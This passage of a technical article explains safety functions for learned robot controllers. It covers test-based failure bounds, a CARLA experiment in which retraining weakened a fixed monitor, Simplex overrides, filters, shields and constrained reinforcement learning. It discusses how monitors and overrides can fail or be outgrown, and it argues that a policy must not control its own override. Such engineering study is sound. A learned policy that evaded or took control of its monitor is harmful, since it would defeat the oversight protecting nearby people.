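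When designers estimate the demand rate, the standard also bars them from assuming that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years. Kenexis calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in IEC 61511, because a team that claims a lower rate has in effect turned its control loop into a SIL 1 safety system. Even with this limit, there is good reason to train the policy to avoid high pressure, since going from one demand a year to one in eleven years would cut the calculated accident rate by a factor of eleven.

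These caps are arguably crude, because an outstanding policy gets the same credit as a mediocre one and neither cap is based on data about neural networks. A developer who wants more credit has to justify it through testing, and the amount of testing required is easy to calculate.

### What a run of successful tests can prove

Suppose the safety function faces n test demands and handles all of them. If its true probability of failure is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

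(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger than 3/n, a clean run would occur less than 5% of the time. Engineers therefore take 3/n as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1, the limit of control-system credit | 30 |
| 0.0044, one hardware channel | about 680 |
| 0.0005, the vessel's target | 6,000 |

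A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the number of demands in the last row would rise to roughly 9,500. The real vessel produces one demand a year, which means nearly all of them have to come from a simulator.

The 6,000 test demands also have to include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in operation. Testing 6,000 slight variations on one pressure surge gives little evidence about how the system will handle a different kind of surge. For a learned stop, the relevant demands are those the policy itself creates, which the developer may not know how to imitate.

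Retraining weakens all of this evidence, because the clean run applied to the old weights and the new weights define a different function with a different p. Unless the developer can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed, the count goes back to zero. Running the old test set again helps if nobody has trained on it since. But developers tend to train on the cases their system got wrong, and a test set used this way no longer measures how the policy handles unfamiliar demands.

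*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls a separate trip an illusory solution to the problem and reports an experiment to show why. The trip seems to avoid the problem because its sensor, logic and valves stay the same, so the developer could measure its PFD once, measure the demand rate again after each training run, and multiply the two.

### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

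Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved the network at five stages of training. A separate monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used laser measurements and hand-written rules to track obstacles and estimate whether the car could still stop in time. If not, it applied the brakes.

Each of the five drivers faced the same 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only during the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that particular crash. They called the proportion of crashes it prevented its coverage, which corresponds to 1 − PFD.

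| Traffic | Driver | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Stage 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Default | Stage 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Stage 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Stage 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice the vehicles | Stage 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Stage 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

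With twice the vehicles, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The difference is small in default traffic, but it is in the same direction at all four traffic levels. An engineer who reused the coverage measured at stage 2 for stage 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

Coverage can fall without the car becoming more dangerous. If the monitor can handle 80 of 100 hazards and training removes 60 of those 80, coverage falls from 80% to 50%, but the same 20 crashes remain. The car becomes less safe only if training also adds hazards that the monitor can't handle. The rise from 0.120 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre suggests that this happened between stages 2 and 5.

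The experiment shows that a better driver can weaken its monitor, but not how often this happens. Terrosi and colleagues recommend repeating the training to measure this. They also warn against applying their numbers to real cars, since the drivers crashed every few kilometres even at the last stage. Until someone has repeated the training with more mature systems, a developer should test the controller and the monitor together after every retraining, which costs much more than testing each alone.

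These results are not a reason to put the stop inside the policy, because the monitor prevented more than half of the crashes for every driver and at every traffic level. A learned stop would have the same problem with changing demands, and its behaviour could also change with every training run. For the pressure vessel, the result means a retrained controller might cause fewer but faster surges, which the shut-off valve is too slow to stop.

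### Spurious trips and missed ones

A trip that fires easily misses fewer hazards and causes more unnecessary shutdowns. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate alongside the required SIL. Designers can move the trip limit or change how many channels must agree to trigger a shutdown. The comparison of options below applies the formulas from Lundteigen and Rausand to the vessel's figures.

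| Arrangement | PFD, no shared causes | PFD, 5% shared | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | As for one channel |
| Either of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | About twice as many |
| Both of two | 0.0088 | 0.0085 | Very few |
| Any two of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | Very few |

Suppose each channel causes a spurious trip once in ten years. Adding a second channel, so that either can trip the shutdown, then prevents about one burst in 12,000 years but causes about 1,200 more unnecessary shutdowns over the same period. That may be worthwhile if people work beside the vessel, but not if it stands alone in a field. Requiring any two of three channels to agree avoids most of this trade-off. If channels never failed from shared causes, this arrangement would fail to trip three times as often as either-of-two, but when 5% of failures have shared causes, the difference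 nearly disappears.

A spurious trip of the vessel mainly interrupts production, but a car that brakes on a false alarm can cause a collision, because the driver behind may not react in time. Terrosi and colleagues note that such collisions are frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, though their simulation left them out. In default traffic with the stage 5 driver, their monitor raised an alarm in about 0.6% of the frames that needed no alarm. At ten frames a second, that is three or four false alarms a minute, too many for a real car to brake at each one.

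Suppose a learned driver creates one crash hazard every 100,000 km and the monitor prevents 60% of the resulting crashes. If the monitor also brakes for no reason once every 1,000 km, it makes 100 false stops over the same distance. It then does more harm than good if over 0.6% of those stops cause an equally serious crash. If training makes the driver ten times safer, the break-even point drops to 0.06%, even if the monitor performs as well as before. A developer who keeps improving the driver therefore has to keep reducing the monitor's false alarms.

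## How does an outside override take control from a learned policy?

The monitor in the CARLA driving experiment prevented more than half of the crashes, but it came with no guarantee about the others. For several other designs, control engineers try to prove that the machine stays out of danger whatever the policy commands. These designs all sit between the policy and the motors, and they differ mainly in when they intervene and how much of the policy's command they keep. The proofs depend on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its computer, which can easily fail to hold on a real machine.

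### Simplex: switching while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture has three parts: the learned controller, a backup controller, and a monitor that determines which of the two is in control. Researchers proposed it in 1994 to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, 2026). The backup can be as simple as a program that brakes the machine to a stop. It doesn't have to do the machine's job well, but engineers must be able to verify that it keeps the machine safe.

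The difficulty is knowing when to switch from the learned policy to the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A monitor that waits for a broken rule therefore acts too late. It has to keep the machine within the smaller set of states from which the backup can still recover. A weaker backup can recover from fewer states, which leaves the policy less room to operate.

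In the basic version, the monitor repeats four steps:

1. Read the machine's current state and the policy's command.
2. Predict the state that this command would produce one step later.
3. If the backup could still recover from the predicted state, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, send the backup's command instead.

A machine that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it, because a command from the policy gets through only if the machine will still be in the set afterwards, and the backup's commands always keep it there. This safety proof requires no assumptions about the policy, so it holds whether the policy is a neural network, a person or a faulty program.

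Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when somebody changes the main controller. A Simplex proof covers every command that a policy could send, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In the CARLA experiment, by contrast, nobody had proved the monitor's rules complete. Further training of the policy made the unchanged monitor less effective, probably because the retrained network more often encountered situations that the rules didn't cover. The same problem occurs in a Simplex system if a retrained policy drives the machine into conditions outside the proof's assumptions.

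### The stopping distance of a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf at 2 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s² but take 0.2 seconds to act, and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. The backup controller brakes to a standstill. If the monitor leaves the policy in control at one check, the robot may need

- 0.2 m before the next check,
- 0.4 m while the brakes take effect, and
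- v²/(2a) = 1.0 m to stop.

The total is 1.6 m. At any shorter distance, the backup has to take over immediately.

That figure holds only if the robot's speed stays constant until the brakes engage, but a policy may keep accelerating until then. If the motors can add 1 m/s², the robot covers 0.645 m in those 0.3 seconds and reaches 2.3 m/s. It then needs another 1.32 m to stop, which raises the threshold to 1.97 m. A separate speed limit of 2 m/s, like the overspeed trip on Omron's robots, would make the additional 37 cm unnecessary.

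The threshold has to be larger for people than for a shelf because people move. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m. The threshold for a person is therefore 3.55 m, more than twice the threshold for a shelf. In a busy aisle, the backup would be in control much of the time.

A formula works here because the robot moves in a straight line. For more complicated machines, the monitor can run a simulation. It starts from the state that the policy's command would produce, simulates the backup's recovery, and checks that the path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the machine can stay safely. A ground robot can end at a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its recovery might end with it circling over clear ground. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings than a set of safe states worked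 out in advance, but its errors grow with the length of the simulated path.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the robot is back in the recoverable set, the policy may immediately repeat the command that caused the problem. The robot then lurches between braking and accelerating, which wears out its motors. To prevent this, the backup can keep control until a separate condition holds, for example until the robot has stopped and a person has inspected it. Alternatively, the monitor can require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it.

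### Auto GCAS: an override on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. It takes control from a human pilot, but the same method applies to a neural network because the monitor uses no information about how the commands are produced.

The system carries a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre instead of computing the best escape for each situation. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training.

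Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A single rescue shows that the override can work in service, but not how often it fails. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust. If that means the system works in 98% of dangerous dives, its probability of failure on demand is 0.02, which would only place it in SIL 1. That is still a large improvement for an unconscious pilot with no other protection.

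The designers put much of their effort into keeping the system from interfering with pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before then. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or turn the system off.

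Unlike a reactor's protection system, which trips when it loses power, Auto GCAS does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a bad navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. These exceptions make sense for an aircraft that usually has a competent pilot. A pilot can interrupt a recovery or shrink the buffer, but a learned controller should not be able to, because it would then have authority over its own override. Only a person or other verified equipment should have these abilities.

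Adding more overrides creates conflicts. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone. If separate monitors handle the two hazards, the system can deal with the ground first and fly into the zone while doing so. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

### Safety filters: changing the command gradually

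Simplex either passes the policy's command unchanged or discards it, whereas a safety filter adjusts it. A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the robot and the shelf, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the shelf, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. So h is the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully now and the brakes acted at once. At 2 m from the shelf and 2 m/s, h is 1 m.

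The filter lets h fall, but no faster than a set multiple γ of its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Far from the shelf, h is large and is allowed to drop quickly. Near the edge of the safe set, it is allowed to drop only slowly, and at zero it must not drop at all.

This rule becomes a limit on the policy's command. Let u be the commanded acceleration, with braking as a negative number. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the rule gives

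u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With γ at 1 per second, the limit at 2 m is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1 m/s², so the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the policy already commands braking of 1.5 m/s², the filter doesn't change the command. If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter sends −1 m/s² to the motors instead. The Simplex monitor would not intervene yet, because its threshold is 1.6 m, or 1.97 m with the margin for acceleration.

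The table compares the two designs for a robot travelling at 2 m/s, using the 1.6 m threshold for Simplex.

| Distance to shelf | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | +1 m/s² | Policy in control |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | Policy in control |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | Policy in control |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | Full braking |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Full braking |

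The filter is gentler than Simplex but starts earlier. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter begins to restrain the robot when the shelf is still 4 m away. Designers can delay this by raising γ. With γ at 2 per second, the filter would let the robot hold its speed 2 m from the shelf, but would then have to brake it more sharply.

The last row of the table also shows that the formula leaves out the brake delay. A robot 1 m from the shelf at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m before its brakes act, so it can't stop in time. One rough correction is to subtract another 0.3v from h, for the brake delay and the interval between checks. This raises the required braking at 2 m from 1 to about 1.2 m/s².

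Real robots have several motors and several limits to respect. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to every limit on u.

Hobbs and colleagues set two conditions for a guarantee. Commands that satisfy the limits must keep the machine in the safe set, and the machine must be physically able to carry out such a command from every state in that set. With one shelf, the second condition holds because the formula never requires more than full braking while h is positive. It is harder to meet with obstacles on several sides, since the command that avoids one may lead into another. If no command satisfies all the limits, the optimisation has no solution and the robot needs a fallback.

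### Shields: blocking actions that break a rule

Some hazards don't depend on distance. A warehouse rule might forbid a robot to enter a loading bay until the gate has closed behind the last truck. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or in what order events must happen. A shield blocks any action that would break the rule, now or later.

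*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute a shield. The designer describes the machine and its surroundings as a finite set of states and lists the actions available in each. The computation treats the surroundings as an opponent trying to cause an accident. In the paper's example, a delivery drone flies north or east across a grid, and the wind can push it off course. If the drone is in the cell beside a building, a gust can drive it into the wall whichever way it goes, so the algorithm marks that cell as dangerous. It then marks the cells from which the wind could force the drone into a dangerous cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked cell.

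The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the policy choose freely and replace an unsafe choice. The first method requires a policy that can accept such a list, while the second works with almost any policy.

Treating the wind as an opponent gives an absolute guarantee, but it may forbid nearly every action. Designers can instead estimate how likely each gust is, and block an action only if the chance of an accident within a fixed number of steps would exceed a limit. Könighofer and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a 5% chance of wind displacing the drone and a horizon of 20 steps. With a limit of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building. With limits of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The shields were also active during training, so they shaped what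 the policy learned.

A probabilistic limit may permit more risk than it seems to. Könighofer and colleagues describe a machine that takes four steps, choosing at each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of an accident. The designer wants to keep the total risk at or below 10%. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the machine could still choose safely from then on. If there is no accident, the shield repeats the same calculation at each later step and allows the risky action again. A policy that takes it all four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked earlier risks would prevent this, but it is harder to compute and tends to be overcautious.

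The number of states can also become unmanageable. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle models with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine logical rules with a backup controller. They turn a logical rule into a small program that reads past events and determines whether the rule is certain to hold, certain to be broken, or still undecided. On a physical machine, finding that the rule is certain to be broken comes too late to prevent it, so they apply the program to predicted events. The policy must supply a series of future commands that ends where the backup can take over. If the series passes the check, the machine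 carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the policy can't supply an acceptable series, the machine follows the stored one, and the backup then takes control permanently.

The method covers only rules whose violation shows up after a finite time, such as "do not enter the bay before the gate closes". It can't ensure that the robot eventually reaches its destination, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so, however long it has been wandering.

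### Black-Box Simplex: checking a stored plan

Ordinary Simplex requires a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. That is easy for a robot that only has to brake. A group of aircraft on crossing paths needs a much more sophisticated backup, perhaps another neural network, and verifying that may be as hard as verifying the policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by checking each of the backup's plans while the machine runs, which allows the system to tolerate a faulty backup.

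At each step, the backup generates a plan, which is a series of commands that starts with the policy's command and should then lead to safety. A checking program simulates the plan. If the machine stays safe throughout and could repeat the last command forever, the program replaces the stored plan with the new one. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan. The machine then carries out the next command in the stored plan.

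The warehouse robot is 1.7 m from the shelf, still moving at 2 m/s. The backup's proposed plan is to follow the policy for 0.1 seconds and then brake. The robot would travel 0.2 m before braking begins, 0.4 m during the brake delay and 1.0 m while stopping, which leaves 0.1 m, so the checking program accepts the plan. At the next check the shelf is 1.5 m away, and the same proposal would put the robot 0.1 m into the shelf. The program rejects it and carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake, and the robot stops 0.1 m from the shelf.

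Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checking program accepts only safe plans. This holds because a safe plan stays safe while the machine follows it. If a check takes too long, the program abandons the check and continues with the stored plan.

A checking program that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the policy would never control the machine. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also show that the policy keeps full control if it always leaves a way to recover, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checking program accepts every safe plan. Real components won't meet these conditions perfectly, but their shortcomings cause unnecessary overrides, not accidents.

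The researchers simulated fifteen F-16s that start around a circle and have to cross it. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two of them collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all fifteen crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. The same networks had produced some unsafe commands, so the improvement came from the checks and stored plans. For this method to work, the computer must simulate the whole group quickly enough at every step, and somebody must define a plan the aircraft can follow indefinitely, such as each one flying its own circle until a person intervenes.

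### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues (preprint September 2025, journal version 2026) tested Simplex with neural networks on two physical machines. In both tests, one chip ran two virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share hardware. The network ran in one, and the monitor and backup ran in the other. The second virtual machine also controlled the motors, so the network's commands had to go through the monitor.

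The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a rotating arm. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod upright. The learned controller was a small network with 769 weights, trained in simulation, and the backup was a standard linear controller. The researchers calculated a region of states from which the backup could restore balance. They measured instability with an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that region. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, switching to the backup when the index reached 1 and back to the network when the index fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time.

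In a recorded run, a push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it further towards falling. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. The test demonstrates the handover well but omits one step of the proof. The monitor checked the current state, not the state the next command would produce, because the computer had little time to spare. Nesti and colleagues accepted this because their region was much smaller than the true recoverable set and the omission caused no problems in their experiments. They also simulated the backup from states along the region's edge, with the physical model varied by 5%, and it always recovered the pendulum.

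The network had to receive the state and return a command within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges took 3.976 milliseconds, only 24 microseconds under the limit. A longer measurement might well have included a late command, so the check for late commands was an important part of the design.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its network received three distances from a laser scanner and returned a forward speed and a turning speed. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person confirmed that it could continue.

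| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Command close to the top speed of about 3 m/s, straight at a wall | The limits slowed the rover and it did not hit the wall |
| Normal run at up to 1 m/s | The rover reached the end without a safety stop |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's commands | The rover swerved more, and the monitor limited its speed near the walls; it reached the end without a safety stop |

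The attack is the most relevant of these tests because it shows the override containing a controller whose behaviour had changed after training. However, Nesti and colleagues show individual runs and give no failure rate over many trials, so the rover results can't be used to estimate a probability of failure on demand.

Protection at the sides also depended partly on the policy. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so larger safety zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. The researchers made the side zones smaller and relied on the network being unable to command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover completed the run, but a speed limit in the monitor's virtual machine would have been a sounder basis for the smaller zones.

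The separation between the two virtual machines was also limited. The network and the monitor used the same laser scanner and ran on the same chip, so a fault in the scanner or the chip could affect both. Nesti and colleagues recommend a module to detect sensor faults but did not build one. Three of the seven researchers also report jobs, board seats or shares at Accelerat, which makes the software that divides the chip. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though the basic handover does not depend on that product.

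### Robot foundation models

The rover's network had about 10,700 weights. Some robots now use foundation models, which are far larger networks trained on broad data, to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for such machines, with a Simplex layer that combines a monitor, a verified backup and shields. The foundation model would describe the scene and suggest plans in a form that ordinary software can check, rather than control the machine directly. It would also have to report when it could not interpret the camera images.

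A Simplex proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the size of the model makes no difference to it, but the list of hazards does change. A robot that only drives needs limits on distance and speed, while one that follows instructions in a kitchen could also put a sealed can in an oven. No formula based on distance and speed covers that, and a monitor that could recognise the mistake might need its own learned vision system. A filter can still guarantee a limit on how fast the robot's arm moves near people, which is useful but covers a small part of what the robot could do wrong.

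### What the guarantees assume

| Design | Physical model | Sensors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup can recover from every state in the set, with the real brakes, load and floor | Position and speed are correct to within the margin | Checking and switching take no longer than the calculation allows |
| Safety filter | The formula for the change in h is right, and the machine can carry out the required command | As for Simplex | The filter updates often enough that the rule also holds between updates |
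| Shield | The model contains every relevant state and response, and any probabilities are right | The shield identifies the current state correctly | The shield acts before each action |
| Black-Box Simplex | The simulation covers the machine's real motion, including disturbances | The simulation starts from the correct state | A late plan is acceptable, but the next stored command must arrive on time |

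Small errors in these assumptions can cause a collision. In the worst case, the policy keeps control for one more check when the robot is at the 1.6 m threshold. If every assumption holds, the robot then stops just as it touches the shelf.

- If a dusty floor reduces the braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the robot hits the shelf at 1 m/s.
- If the sensor reads 10 cm too far, it hits at 0.63 m/s.
- If the computer misses one check, it hits at 0.89 m/s.

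The impact speeds are high because a braking robot loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance. An error of 10 cm is only 6% of the threshold, yet it leaves the robot with almost a third of its original speed.

Engineers can include such errors in the calculation. A threshold of 2.23 m covers the dusty floor, the sensor error and the missed check together. It is 40% longer than the original, so on a clean floor with a good sensor the robot will often brake for shelves it could have approached safely. A larger margin would not help with an obstacle the sensor misses entirely. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about shields, which can keep a drone out of any state marked as a collision but can't ensure that its vision system classifies an object correctly.

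## Can the safety function be trained into the policy?

External overrides work for hazards that engineers can put into a formula, such as the distance to a shelf. A network that already processes camera images might also learn to avoid a knife balanced on the edge of a worktop, or a vase behind the robot's arm. Developers can try to teach it this by penalising unsafe behaviour, limiting how much of it is allowed, or building a correction into the network.

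### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method changes the score. If r is the reward for the task and c is a safety cost, say 1 for each collision, training maximises the expected total of

r − wc,

where w is a weight that the developer chooses.

Choosing w is difficult. Suppose a warehouse robot gains 10 points by taking a shortcut through a doorway, where it hits someone once in 1,000 trips. With w at 1,000, the shortcut gains 10 points and loses 1 on average, so training favours it. The weight has to exceed 10,000 before the longer route scores better. But early in training the robot also bumps into boxes, and if each bump loses 10,000 points, standing still may be the best behaviour that the program finds.

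### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed weight with a limit. The developer chooses a budget b, and training looks for the weights θ that

maximise J_R(θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to J_C(θ) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over runs, t counts the steps in a run, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty weight that changes during training. The program alternates between two updates:

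1. Adjust θ to increase J_R − λJ_C.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)), where η is a small step size.

λ grows while the policy is over budget, so violations are penalized more heavily, and shrinks once the policy is under budget, so the task counts for more.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They started λ at 0.001 and set η to 0.035. Their budget for one navigation task was about 2.3 violations per run, so an average of 12 would add 0.34 to λ at the next update, and an average of 1.9 would subtract 0.014. Violations usually fell below the budget within the first million or so of the 15 million training steps. The adjustable multiplier also reached a higher success rate than any fixed penalty they tried that met the same budget.

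### An average budget permits rare disasters

Suppose the budget is 1 per run. In 999 runs out of 1,000, a robot has minor scrapes with an average cost of 0.5. In the remaining run it hits a person, which the developer has given a cost of 400. The average is

(999 × 0.5 + 400) / 1,000 ≈ 0.90,

so the policy meets its budget. Fifty of these robots, each making 20 runs a day, would hit about one person a day.

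The developer could raise the cost of hitting a person to 1,000, which would bring the average to 1.5 and put it over the budget. However, the training program can only react to collisions in its sample. If each update uses 32 runs, 97% of updates contain no such collision. In those updates, the program measures an average cost of 0.5 and lowers λ, which makes the policy less careful.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to expected-cost budgets for this reason and argues that catastrophic failures need a limit of zero. Developers can also limit the average cost of only the worst runs, which helps somewhat. In one simulated test from *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the average cost of the worst 90% of runs had to stay below 10. The trained policy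 averaged 7.90 over all runs, but 16% of its runs exceeded 10. Applying the limit to the worst half of runs reduced that share to 11%.

### Layers that correct the action

A developer can also restrict what the network can output. If the last step of the network squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.5, the commanded speed can't exceed 0.5 m/s whatever the weights are.

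A projection layer does the same for limits that depend on the situation. It replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, as a safety filter does. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the formula for a single limit of the form a·v ≥ k, where v is the commanded velocity:

v_safe = v + (k − a·v)a / ‖a‖², whenever v breaks the limit.

Suppose a shelf stands 0.5 m to the east and the robot may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. Then a = (−1, 0) and k = −0.5. If the network proposes 1 m/s east and 0.4 m/s north, a·v is −1, which breaks the limit. The formula adds (−0.5, 0), so the robot moves east at 0.5 m/s and still moves north at 0.4 m/s. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, the training program can calculate how each weight affects the corrected command and train the network with the layer in place.

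Whether such a layer counts as part of the policy depends on where a and k come from. If a laser scanner supplies the distance, the limit holds whatever the weights are, so the layer works as an outside filter stored in the same file. If the network estimates the distance from an image, a bad estimate produces a bad limit, which the layer enforces exactly. In both cases the layer runs on the policy's computer.

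### What SafeVLA achieved

Zhang and colleagues built simulated homes with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles the robot has seen but can no longer see, crowded fragile objects, precariously placed objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. They weighted all violations equally and set the limit at 20% of the number that the same starting model committed after ordinary reinforcement learning.

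| Task | Trained for the task only | Fixed safety penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84% compared with training for the task only, and the success rate rose slightly. The higher success rate matters because a policy can also reduce its cost by doing less. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a simulated racing task in which no policy completed even one of seven route stages in 1,000 test runs. Average cost rose almost in step with the distance driven, so a low cost mostly meant the car had hardly moved.

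SafeVLA was still far from a safety function in the engineering sense. Its budget for finding an object allows more than two violations per run. The policy had no severe runs (cost above 10), but the correlations in the paper imply that this comparison used only about 190 runs. By the 3/n rule, that is too few to rule out a severe run every hundred or so.

The total also hid a rise in violations involving dangerous equipment, from 0.020 per run after ordinary training to 0.065 with SafeVLA. Both numbers are small, and the difference may be due to chance. But Zhang and colleagues put all five hazards into one total, so training could lower it by preventing several minor violations while allowing a rare, serious one. Separate limits for each hazard, or larger penalties for serious harm, would reduce that problem.

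The training scenes mattered a great deal. Training the policy in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards raised its cost in the object search from 1.85 to 5.01 and lowered its success rate to 64.5%. Both results were slightly worse than those of the fixed penalty with the full set of scenes.

A newer method, *ShieldVLA* (2026), trains a second network to estimate which states the robot can still recover from. The policy learns to pursue the task inside that region and to recover near its edge, much as a Simplex monitor divides these jobs between two controllers. Across five benchmarks, the average cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and the success rate was 0.13 higher. But because the boundary is learned, the method has no equivalent of the Simplex proof.

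### Training and outside filters on the same task

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal across a flat area with obstacles, using a penalty for unsafe commands, a filter that corrected those commands, or both. They then tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on during the test | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
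| No safety measure | No | 51.4% |
| Penalty | No | 91.9% |
| Penalty and filter | No | 92.7% |
| Filter | Yes | 98.8% |
| Penalty and filter | Yes | 99.0% |

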